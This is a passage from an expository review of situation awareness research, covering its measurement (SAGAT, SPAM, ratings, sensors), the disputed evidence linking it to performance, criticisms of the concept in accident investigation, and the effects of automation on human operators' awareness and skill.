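Klein and Endsley differ on where understanding ends and deciding begins. In Klein's RPD model, a typical action is part of what the commander recognises. Endsley puts the action outside SA, in a script that the recognised situation calls up. The difference matters little in a routine fire, since both say that the action comes to mind almost at once. It matters more when something goes wrong. An investigator using Endsley's division can say that a commander understood the fire but had learned the wrong response to it, while one using the RPD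 model would more naturally say that the commander lacked the right kind of experience.

Endsley also objects to sorting all decisions into analytic and intuitive, because "intuitive" then covers both a novice's guess and an expert's recognition. She proposes a scale that runs from arbitrary through analytic to holistic. People can choose arbitrarily whenever they are short of time or unwilling to make the effort, but to decide holistically they must know enough to recognise the situation as a whole. One person may use all three on different parts of the same problem. The scale fits Klein's view that recognition depends on experience, and it helps researchers avoid mistaking speed for skill.

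The relation to sensemaking is more disputed. Klein treats SA as a state of knowledge and sensemaking as the process of reaching it, including the strategies people use and the obstacles they meet. Endsley also separates the process from the state, but she calls the process situation assessment and regards sensemaking as one part of it, the deliberate effort to explain what has happened. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) compares sensemaking and other newer accounts with her model, which she argues critics have misunderstood.

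Two examples support Endsley's narrower use of the word "sensemaking". The controller with two converging aircraft needs SA but hardly any sensemaking, because she has nothing to puzzle over. The banker with the pain in his face needed someone to make sense of it, and projecting his condition a few minutes ahead would not have helped. However, the data/frame model describes in more detail what people do when an explanation starts to fail. The Major in Afghanistan spent weeks comparing two rival explanations, which is not one of Endsley's three responses to a surprise.

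People may still be working out a situation after they have decided how to act, although these accounts could suggest that understanding comes first. In a 1991 study, Kathleen Mosier and Thomas Chidester found that aircrews made quick judgements from a few critical items of information, then spent more time and effort checking whether they had been right. The best crews obtained a substantial part of their information after making the decision.

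## Can situation awareness be measured, and does it predict performance?

To test whether good SA goes with good performance, researchers have to measure the two separately. A 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews counted 38 tools for measuring SA. Some are sets of questions about the situation, some are ratings by the person or an observer, and others are based on signals such as eye movements or brain activity.

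### Freezing the simulation

The best-known tool for measuring situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the displays, asks what is going on, and then resumes the task. The researcher can score each answer as right or wrong because they know the true state of the simulation.

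Researchers write the questions by working out what a person must perceive, understand and predict to meet the goals of the job. They are usually advised to let people work for at least three minutes before the first freeze, leave three to six minutes between freezes, and ask 10 to 15 questions within two minutes. They should also score each level of SA separately.

*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a simulated task that included managing fuel tanks. After each trial, people answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness, drawn at random from a bank of 91. A Level 1 question might ask whether a particular pump was on. A Level 2 question might ask whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on the state of every connected pump and how the pumps interact. Someone who guessed every answer would get nine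 right on average, so a score of nine is no evidence of awareness.

Suppose a designer wants to compare two air traffic displays, and the new one draws a line showing where each aircraft will be in two minutes. Twenty controllers use both. The simulation freezes three times with each display, and at each freeze every controller answers four questions per level of situation awareness. This gives 240 answers per level for each display. All the numbers in this example are invented.

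| Level | Old display, correct | New display, correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | 192 (80%) | 180 (75%) | −5 points |
| 2. Comprehension | 156 (65%) | 180 (75%) | +10 points |
| 3. Projection | 120 (50%) | 156 (65%) | +15 points |

The designer must then check whether chance could explain the changes. If the controllers' individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points at every level, the standard error of the average change is 20 ÷ √20, or about 4.5 points. With 20 controllers, an average change is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard if it is more than about 2.1 standard errors from zero. The gains in projection (3.4 standard errors) and comprehension (2.2) are both significant, but the loss in perception (1.1) could easily be due to chance.

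The designer can still look at the Level 1 questions one by one. If most of the drop in correct answers comes from questions about altitude, the new lines may be covering the altitude labels. The designer would have missed this with only a single total for each display (65% and 72%).

### Asking while the work goes on

A controller doesn't have to remember an aircraft's call sign if she knows where to find it. Francis Durso and colleagues therefore developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which people answer questions while the displays stay on, and the main score is how quickly they answer. Someone with good SA should be quick because they either know the answer or know where to look.

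Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tested SPAM, SAGAT and self-ratings on the same 12 air traffic control instructors, who averaged almost 19 years in the job. In the SPAM trials, a telephone rang while the controller was directing simulated traffic. When the controller answered, an experimenter read a question and timed the reply. Three of the six questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict.

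The researchers measured performance partly by counting the instructions each controller would still have needed to give when a scenario ended to get every flight out of the sector. Controllers with a better grasp of the future left fewer instructions, but those with a better grasp of the present left more. Durso and colleagues suggest that a controller can concentrate on the present at the expense of the future. This is tentative, since 12 people answered only six questions per method and the researchers used a lenient statistical threshold (0.15) for choosing predictors. An earlier study of chess players by Durso's group is compatible with it, though. Questions about the current position separated good players from novices, but only questions about the future separated masters from intermediate players.

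Unlike SAGAT, SPAM lets people put off a question until they are less busy, so the researcher may learn about their SA only in calmer moments. A slow answer may also mean that the person is busy rather than that she has lost track. Other real-time probes have similar problems, although researchers can disguise the questions as part of the job, for instance by having an actor play a colleague who asks them.

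### Ratings and sensors

The most common self-rating scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In the version that Durso and colleagues used, controllers marked a line to show how much attention the task demanded, how much they had available, how well they understood the situation and how good their SA was. The scale is inexpensive and works for almost any job, but people can't report what they don't know they missed. The crew over the Everglades might have rated their awareness highly until shortly before the crash.

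Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT found no significant correlation between them. SART scores are more closely related to confidence and workload, and people may rate their awareness higher after a success. Confidence is still worth measuring alongside SA because it matters whether people realise they have lost track of the situation.

Observer ratings are common in health care, where a trained expert watches a surgeon or anaesthetist and scores their behaviour. The observer can see someone check a monitor but has to guess what the person understood from it. On several of these scales, observers agree less about SA than about skills such as communication.

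Sensors would let researchers follow SA continuously without interrupting anyone. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that compared sensor readings with a direct measure of SA. Measures of deliberate eye movements, such as how long people looked at something, were related to SA scores. Results for heart measures were mixed. The few studies of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, all gave positive results.

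Two newer experiments support EEG. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues found that an EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after they allowed for workload, difficulty and performance. Infrared measurements of blood oxygen in the brain did not. In *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* (2026), Shen, Clark and colleagues combined six sensors to predict whether each of 31 people had high or low SA, and EEG contributed most. Their model did better than simple guessing strategies for perception and comprehension, but for projection it was not significantly better than giving the same answer every time. If Durso's group is right about the importance of the future, projection is also where sensors would be most useful. Researchers judge sensors mainly by how well they reproduce people's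 answers to questions, so any fault in the questions also affects the sensor measures.

### Do freezes test memory or disturb the task?

Once the displays go blank, people have to answer from memory. In one experiment, Gugerty found that people forgot information about a changing scene in the 14 seconds it took them to report it. But in two studies reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley found that the length of the delay had only a minor effect on SAGAT scores. Her later review also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. A person with good SA presumably understands the situation well enough to recall it for a minute or two, unlike someone memorising a random list.

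Another memory problem with SAGAT is harder to dismiss. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which teams planned a task by voice alone, with video, or with shared data. SAGAT scores fell as the equipment got better, apparently because people relied on it for information they would otherwise have had to remember. Choosing equipment by these scores would have meant choosing the voice-only system. SPAM suits this situation better because people can use their equipment to answer.

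The other worry is that stopping the task changes how people do it. According to Endsley's review, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, whereas SPAM did one or the other in 6 of 15. But de Winter and colleagues cite an experiment by McGowan and Banbury in which people did worse with the interruptions than without them. A small study can also miss a real effect, so finding no significant harm doesn't rule harm out. Sarter and Woods, two critics of SAGAT, also argue that a question can itself prompt people to recall things and treat them as important. For example, a pilot who has just been asked about fuel may watch it more closely afterwards.

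On this evidence, freezes probably do little harm to performance in a simulator. They are usually impossible in real work, because nobody can pause an operation or a flight to ask questions.

De Winter and colleagues propose measuring situation awareness through eye movements instead. They had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and people wrote down the state of the dials. The researchers also scored how often each person looked at a dial while its pointer was crossing. The share of crossings people caught correlated at 0.78 with this looking score, but only weakly with the scores from their written reports.

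This is a large difference, but the task favours eye movements as a measure. A person can hardly catch a crossing without looking at the dial, so the looking score is almost part of the performance it is supposed to predict. De Winter and colleagues make the same objection to a driving study in which SAGAT questions about what would happen next predicted scores on a test of anticipating hazards. People watching the dials also had little to understand and no reason to remember a reading once it had passed. In a job with more to interpret, someone can look at the right instrument and misunderstand it.

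### What it means for a measure to be sensitive

The most extensive comparison of SAGAT with SPAM is *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021). It covers 243 studies and reports that SAGAT was sensitive in 94%, other real-time probes in 73% and SPAM in 64%. A measure counts as sensitive in a study if it detected a difference in SA that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between two displays or between experts and novices.

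The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley recommends, with freezes during the scenario, separate analysis of each level or question, and enough participants. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%. It is reasonable to judge a tool by how it performs when people use it properly, but larger samples make any measure more likely to detect a difference, so sample size may explain part of the rise.

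The definition also assumes that the expected difference was real. If a new display had no effect on SA, Endsley's method would count an accurate measure as a failure for showing no difference, and would count a false alarm as a success. False alarms are a real possibility because, according to Bakdash and colleagues, whose criticism of the review is described below, a study needed only one significant difference to count as a success. If researchers test ten independent questions at the 5% level and the display affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

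The 2026 review of reviews drew all its evidence for SAGAT's validity from reviews by Endsley, who invented the tool. This is less of a concern because the studies she covered were by many different researchers. The reviewers still recommend SAGAT as the best current practice, since most other tools have hardly any evidence behind them.

### How strongly is SA related to performance?

The correlation between measured situation awareness and performance varies widely across studies. De Winter and colleagues list a correlation of 0.81 between SAGAT scores and performance among 16 people doing a surgical task, and no significant correlation among 42 people controlling simulated missiles. Small samples explain some of this variation. If a study of 24 people finds a correlation of 0.33, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.65.

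A meta-analysis pools such results to get a steadier estimate. The largest one on this question, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (2021) by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, combined 678 correlations between SA and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA. The average correlation was 0.26. A 2020 preprint of the same analysis, with 492 correlations from 38 papers, found an average of 0.24, so the added data barely changed the estimate.

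Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. Here 0.26² is 0.07, so differences in measured SA account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Skill, luck, measurement error and other factors account for the rest. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average SA will perform above average, compared with 50% if SA made no difference.

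Individual correlations also vary widely around the average. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that they could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60. A correlation of 0.60 would mean that SA accounts for 36% of the variation in performance, while −0.15 would mean that people with better SA do slightly worse, as Durso's controllers did when they had a good grasp of the present.

Bakdash and colleagues conclude that SA's validity for performance is weak on average. They use "validity" to mean how well SA captures the mental processes that performance depends on. They warn that improving SA through training or displays may not meaningfully improve performance, and they suggest revising the major theories.

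### How selecting significant results inflates the estimate

Endsley's review is much more favourable, reporting average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, traced the difference to how she chose the results. She averaged only positive correlations that were statistically significant or close to significant. She also gave a paper the full score for predicting performance if it contained at least one significant correlation, however many others it reported.

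The first of these rules sets a minimum for the average. The typical paper had 24 participants, and with that many people a correlation must reach about 0.27 to count as even nearly significant, so lower correlations are excluded. For papers of this size, the average would therefore be above 0.27 even if SA had no connection with performance.

Under the second rule, papers that test more correlations tend to score higher. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. With three independent correlations, the typical number, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or 79%. A paper with ten correlations would almost certainly get the full score.

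To see how much this mattered, Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers. Just over half had failed Endsley's test, and restoring them lowered the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.29.

| Analysis | Results included | Average correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley's review (average of three types of measure) | Significant or nearly significant only | 0.46 | 21% |
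| Reanalysis of 38 of its papers | All 241 reported in detail | 0.29 | 8% |
| Bakdash and colleagues' meta-analysis | 678 from 77 papers | 0.26 | 7% |

Even 0.29 may be too high, because some papers reported their results selectively. In 14 of them, the researchers tested a total of 139 further correlations but either left them out or said only that they were not significant. Ten papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One with 10 participants reported a correlation as though there were 54, which makes a chance result look much more reliable than it is.

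*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, describes the relationship between SA and task performance as moderate and positive. This fits both the lower and higher estimates, since researchers conventionally call a correlation of about 0.3 medium. The study mainly examined influences on SA, and of the seven factors it considered, the type of task had the strongest association. The relationship between SA and performance may also vary by task, in which case a single average for aviation, surgery and driving may not describe any of them well.

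### What the disagreement turns on

Endsley defends her selection by arguing, reasonably, that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures." Knowing the fuel level should help a pilot manage fuel, but there is no reason it should predict how smoothly he lands. An average correlation that mixes relevant and irrelevant pairs of measures, or includes people without the skill to use their SA, will be lower than the theory requires.

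However, she decided which results were relevant by whether they were significant, which makes the argument circular. If a missing correlation is irrelevant by definition, no result can count against the theory. Researchers could avoid this by using the task analysis that supplies the SAGAT questions to state, before collecting data, which questions should predict which measures of performance, and then reporting every result.

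The low average could also come from poor measurement. Random error in either score weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of SA score × reliability of performance score)

Reliability is the share of variation in a score that is not random error. If, for illustration, SAGAT and performance scores each had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.26 between them would mean a true correlation of 0.52. Researchers have published little on SAGAT's actual reliability, but in one study of nursing students it ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. The largest study that de Winter and colleagues discuss, with 190 people in a driving simulator, found a correlation of 0.44. They think the correlation may have been higher because the study averaged each person's scores over at least 84 trials, which removes much of the random error.

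Better measurement would not show that SA causes good performance, though, because intelligent people may do well both at answering SA questions and at the job. De Winter and colleagues cite a study of 89 people in which, once the researchers had accounted for standard mental tests, adding SAGAT improved predictions of air traffic control performance too little to be worthwhile. This suggests that SAGAT partly measures general ability. SA could still affect performance, because ability could help people perform better by improving their SA.

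An experiment can control for differences in ability by randomly assigning people to different displays, then measuring both SA and performance. If a display improves both, better SA may explain the better performance, although the display could also have made the work easier in some other way. If it improves only SA, designers have the problem that Bakdash and colleagues warn about. Tests of a display, or of a person working with an AI system, therefore need to measure performance as well as SA.

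## Does situation awareness explain failures or only label them?

In an experiment, researchers can measure a person's SA before anyone knows how the task will turn out, but accident investigators work backwards from the outcome. They often conclude that someone "lost situation awareness", and critics have argued since the 1990s that this phrase explains nothing and can do harm. Some of their criticism concerns only careless use of the term, but some also applies to Endsley's theory.

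### The circularity objection

Suppose an investigator says a crew flew into a hill because they had lost SA, but his only evidence that they had lost it is that they flew into the hill. John Flach (1995) warned against this circular reasoning in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*. He called SA "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when it is treated as a cause. He thought it was useful as a description of something researchers still have to explain, because it leads them to ask how equipment design affects performance.

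Investigators can also reason in a circle about complacency, or insufficient suspicion. They say that a crew lost SA because they were complacent, and infer the complacency from the loss of SA. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, says American investigators reasoned this way about a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in which a crew took off from the wrong runway and 49 people died.

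Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) reply that SA is measurable and distinct from performance. If a researcher freezes a simulation two minutes before a conflict and the controller doesn't know the aircraft are converging, the researcher has evidence of poor SA before any error occurs. This answers the charge of circularity for experiments.

It also answers the charge for some accidents. The crew of the USS Vincennes reported aloud that the airliner was descending, while the ship's own data showed it climbing. The inquiry therefore had evidence, apart from the shooting itself, that the crew held a false belief. When a crew die without saying what they believed, investigators may have only the instrument readings and the crew's actions, which makes Flach's objection much harder to answer.

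However, independent evidence of a false belief is only part of an explanation. An investigator who stops at "loss of SA" has only described what went wrong. The crew's belief that the airliner was descending helps explain why they fired, but not why they believed it. Endsley traces that belief to displays that didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing.

### The folk-model objection

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader criticism. They took the term "folk model" from the philosopher Stephen Stich and use it to mean a common-sense explanation of behaviour. Their main example is the idea that automation makes people complacent, but they meant the criticism to cover SA too. They argue that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. They also argue that no evidence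 can refute it, and that people extend it to situations it was never meant for. They want researchers to study performance more and uncertain states of mind less.

The charge of relabelling is weaker against SA than against complacency. Endsley divides SA into levels, and researchers who use SAGAT divide it further, into questions such as whether the fuel in a particular tank is rising. Nadine Sarter and David Woods doubted that anyone could list the most important contents of SA, because the meaning of any piece of data depends on its context. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation Awareness: valid or fallacious?*, question the usefulness of a concept so hard to define. Endsley's method partly avoids this difficulty by deriving the questions from the goals of a particular job. But a list written in advance may leave out what matters in an unforeseen emergency.

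Parasuraman and colleagues also deny that SA is unfalsifiable. SA is a concept, like fatigue, and so is neither true nor false, but the claim that people with better SA perform better at a given task can be false. Researchers have tested such claims and found a weak average relationship between SA and performance, so evidence can at least count against the theory.

Testing the theory counts only if its defenders accept the unfavourable results. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) replied in *Human factors and ergonomics* to two critics who had described their discipline as fading. They write that Parasuraman and colleagues "thoroughly debunked" the folk-model critique. They dismiss the low average correlation on the grounds that the meta-analysis ignored which aspects of SA should affect which aspects of performance. They prefer Endsley's own review, in which 89% of studies found that objective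 measures of SA predicted performance. That review gave a study credit for a single significant correlation, so the percentage can't settle the matter. And if defenders decided which correlations were relevant only after seeing the results, the theory would be irrefutable, as Dekker and Hollnagel alleged.

Researchers who study performance alone, as proposed, can also overlook why a person did not act. A controller who gives no instructions for a minute may have missed a conflict, or may have seen it and decided to wait. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but she might need a better display only if she missed the conflict.

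### Hindsight and blame

Joost de Winter suggested in 2014 that researchers could end these arguments by treating SA as a name for whatever their tests measure, without claiming that it represents anything real. Dekker calls this "an ethical cop-out", because people outside the laboratory do treat SA as real, and as something a competent person should not lose. According to Dekker, 85% of the reports Australia's air safety investigators produced in 1996 referred to a loss of SA. In one criminal case, prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore negligently caused an accident that killed two people. A coroner used almost the same words about the crew of an American jet that bombed the wrong village in Afghanistan in 2007, killing three British soldiers.

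Dekker's central argument is that "loss of situation awareness" is a product of hindsight, just the difference between what a person knew then and what the investigator knows now. After an accident, anyone can find a fact that the person didn't know and that would have changed the outcome. In court, this gap in knowledge can become a breach of duty. Dekker imagines a lawyer who gets a doctor to agree with a leading journal that good care requires accurate SA. The lawyer then asks whether the doctor knew that a particular drug combination had caused this patient problems 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor did not know this.

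In a rejoinder that Carsten and Vanderhaegen summarise, Endsley denies that the concept implies blame and says it helps people design better systems. Her list of errors supports her, since it starts with data that were unavailable or hard to detect. But it also includes "failure to monitor or observe data", which a prosecutor could quote without asking why the person was looking elsewhere.

Knowing the outcome can bias someone's decision about which facts were relevant. Researchers who use SAGAT write their questions before they know how the simulation will end, whereas the imaginary lawyer chose his after the patient had died. An investigator could reduce this bias by describing the situation to other practitioners, without telling them the outcome, and asking what they would have needed to know. Few doctors would probably mention a drug reaction from 18 years before. Dekker's argument is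 therefore a sound objection to judgements that depend on hindsight, including many in accident reports, but not to measurements that researchers plan in advance.

### Distributed situation awareness

A third group of critics would keep the term but apply it to whole systems of people and equipment. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) defines distributed SA as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". In the paper's example, a fire crew deals with a chemical leak, and each part of the system holds different information and passes on only some of it.

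| Holder | What it senses | What it works out | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas analyser | Level of toxic gas | The level is above a set threshold | A warning on its display |
| Firefighter | The reading on the display | The gas is dangerous, so he must leave | A pause in the doorway |
| Incident commander | The firefighter's pause | The gas is a risk to the whole crew | An order to return to the vehicles |

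The commander never learns the gas level and doesn't need to. He and the firefighter have different jobs, so their pictures of the situation have to be compatible but don't have to be identical. One part of the system can also make up for another, for example when the analyser warns a firefighter who hasn't noticed the gas. The table also shows a weakness in the system, because the commander depends on a pause that a newcomer to the crew might not understand.

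To map a larger system, Stanton and colleagues studied simulated attacks on a British frigate at a naval training school. An observer sat behind an officer, listened to the radio through the officer's console, and recorded speech, gestures and written notes. The researchers combined these records with an analysis of the crew's tasks and interviews using Klein's critical decision method. They used this material to draw three networks showing who communicated with whom, how the crew's goals were related, and how the kinds of information the crew needed were connected. An analyst can use these networks to look for information that one person had and another needed but never received.

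Endsley objects that a display contains data but is not aware of anything. She also worries that a system would count as having good SA as long as somebody or something in it held the information. The first point is largely about words, since Stanton and colleagues say that equipment has SA "at least in the sense" that it holds relevant information, and Endsley can accept that. On the second point, their method is meant to detect information that never reaches the person who needs it. In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton rewrite Dekker's courtroom scene so that the doctor can say the information about the drugs was somewhere in the system but didn't get to him. The lawyer then calls fourteen more witnesses, including the designer, the computer programmer and the chief executive.

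These authors claim that their approach also removes the circularity Flach described. They explain a system's loss of SA by saying that SA is an emergent property, meaning one that arises from the interactions between the parts and belongs to none of them. That describes SA but doesn't explain why the system lost it. If the accident is the only evidence for the loss, "the system lost SA" is as circular as "the pilot lost SA". The useful part of their analysis is the map of which messages did or didn't get through, which an investigator can check against records. Hindsight is still a problem, because after an accident an investigator can always find a message that would have prevented it.

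Stanton and colleagues accept that the approach leaves out differences between individuals, and they say it does not replace theories of individual SA. It can show that a warning reached a pilot's display, but not whether the pilot understood it.

### Endsley's reply to her critics

In her 2015 review of the criticisms, Endsley identifies seven "fallacies" about SA. She denies that the three levels form a fixed sequence, that her model is static, that it is a traditional information-processing model, and that it describes SA as strictly in the head. She points out that the model includes a feedback loop, in which people act on the environment and take in the results.

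Wickens agreed with her list. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science*, concede that the model is not linear, but say that numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 encourages people to read it that way, as does the way researchers often use it. Endsley is therefore right that the theory doesn't require perception, comprehension and projection to happen in strict order, but this doesn't justify studies that treat them as if they did.

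Other critics object to a view Endsley does hold. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, contrasts two views of the mind. In the first, mind and world are separate, and researchers concentrate on structures in the mind. In the second, which he traces to a different theory of meaning, the mind is a means of adapting to what a situation demands, so researchers have to study mind and situation as one system. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues make a related criticism of the assumption that there is a "ground truth", a correct description of the situation against which researchers can score a person's answers. They argue that experts' pictures of a situation often leave out some of the facts, that several pictures may work equally well, and that people change the situations they are in.

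The last point makes projection hard to score. Suppose a controller correctly predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and turns one of them away. Her prediction does not come true, because she acted on it, so a researcher who scored it against later events would mark her wrong. The researcher could instead ask what would have happened if nobody had intervened, but only where someone can calculate the answer. That is easy for two aircraft on straight courses, but it was not possible for the Major in Afghanistan, whose own visit to the governor was part of the situation he was trying to understand.

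This objection applies to the theory, but it limits the theory's range more than it refutes it. An aircraft has an altitude whatever the pilot believes, so the pilot can be wrong about it. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues similarly consider models of individuals appropriate for closed, highly scripted tasks, such as a pilot's pre-flight checks, and recommend models of teams or whole systems for other problems.

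### What an investigator would recommend

In 2007 a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang in Victoria, Australia, killing eleven of the train's passengers. The official investigation found no causal role for the train, the truck, the roads and tracks, or the warning lights. It concluded that the truck driver had not responded to the lights in time but could not determine why. Prosecutors charged him with culpable driving causing death and negligently causing serious injury, arguing that he had failed to keep a proper lookout. A jury acquitted him. The case shows that prosecutors can blame people for what they failed to notice without using the term SA, so dropping the term would not end the practice Dekker objects to.

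An investigator who wrote only that the driver had lost SA could recommend little except punishment or a reminder to look harder. Using Endsley's theory, the investigator would also ask why the driver missed the lights. The driver had used the crossing about once a week for seven years, roughly 350 times, without meeting a train, and he said he had checked the lights and not seen them flashing. Endsley's account of expectation offers a plausible reason, since someone who has never seen the lights flash may rely on what he expects when he glances at them. Telling drivers to be careful would do little about this, so a sensible recommendation would be a warning that doesn't depend on a glance. The authorities did later install barriers, brighter lights, rumble strips and advance warning signs.

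Salmon, Walker and Stanton ask why the crossing had not been upgraded. Information about earlier near misses had not spread through the organisations responsible for it. The risk assessment method had not rated the crossing dangerous enough for an early upgrade, and money for upgrades was short. Physical features of the site also hid approaching trains. Their analysis implies that the railway should change how it reports near misses, ranks crossings and pays for upgrades, which could prevent crashes at crossings where nobody has died.

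They criticise the new barriers and lights as an attempt to fix a "broken" driver. This seems unfair, because their own analysis counts the delay in installing full barriers among the failures that led to the crash. Barriers would protect the next inattentive driver at Kerang, and better reporting might get barriers to other crossings sooner. An investigator could miss the need for better reporting by considering only the driver's awareness. But without considering the driver's awareness at all, an investigator might not learn why a driver who says he checked the lights did not see them flashing, and so might choose the wrong kind of warning.

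## What happens to a person's awareness and skill when a machine does the work?

People who supervise reliable machines are in much the same position as the truck driver at Kerang, who had never met a train at the crossing. Because the machine is nearly always right, they learn to expect that checking it will find nothing. As a result, they have difficulty noticing a fault and taking over after the machine has been doing the work. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

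### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. They therefore do the work only when it is hardest, and without the practice they would have gained from doing it regularly.

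An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only monitored an automated plant for a long time may become inexperienced again. When he takes over and the output starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he is out of practice.

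Knowledge of the process also fades with disuse, and people develop it only by using it and seeing the results. When Bainbridge wrote, the supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand. She worried that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would never acquire.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process and work out what it was likely to do next and how they would have to respond. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

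If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator monitoring it also has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Her paper is an argument with few measurements. One piece of evidence is that operators at a plant she knew of switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them. But her claims are specific enough that researchers have been able to test several of them.

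### Three ways to fall out of the loop

In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) traces the loss of situation awareness (SA) to poor monitoring, passive processing and changes in the feedback people get from the system.

Monitoring fails partly because people can't keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, puts the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. An alarm can detect the problem instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

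In passive processing, a person sees the information but does less with it. A controller who has to separate two aircraft must work out where each is going. If a computer separates them, she can look at the same two tracks without working this out, and so reach Level 1 SA but not Level 2 or 3.

Feedback can get worse because a designer removes information the operator no longer seems to need, or because the machine compensates for a fault and so makes it harder to see. Suppose a tank starts to leak and an automatic controller opens the inlet valve to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then the level drops with little warning. Bainbridge recommends that machines monitor for such unusual adjustments and "fail obviously".

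In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when such a system fails. People made route choices in a simulated driving task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules. Across five levels of automation, they decided alone, received a recommendation, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or left everything to the system. The system then broke down and they had to decide for themselves.

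People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the breakdown than those who had worked by hand. They still knew the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant for their goal. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought passive processing was the most likely cause. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decision. This was a laboratory task with simple choices, so we can't infer from it how long a pilot or plant operator would take to recover.

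### Complacency and automation bias

People can miss a machine's error because they don't check its work, which researchers usually call complacency, or because they accept its answer over other evidence, which is usually called automation bias.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed in 1993 that people can become complacent when monitoring an automatic system. People steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while the system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the missed faults.

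Dekker and Hollnagel objected that "complacency" merely renames the failure to notice something. But this experiment identifies two conditions that produce the failure, steady performance by the machine and competition from other tasks. The failure also seems less like a character flaw, because a busy person has to neglect something and it is reasonable to choose a system that has worked steadily.

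Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in 1999. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time.

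The missed events are errors of omission, which complacency could also explain, since a student who trusts the aid may stop reading the gauges. Following bad advice is an error of commission, which a student could make even after reading the gauges, by deciding that the aid must be right. Reminding people to check the gauges may help with complacency, but someone who has checked them and still follows the aid needs a reason to trust the gauges more. The students had been given such a reason, but most still followed the bad advice.

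### Do failures get worse as automation increases?

If automation takes over more of a task, people should do better while it works and worse when it fails. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea using their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

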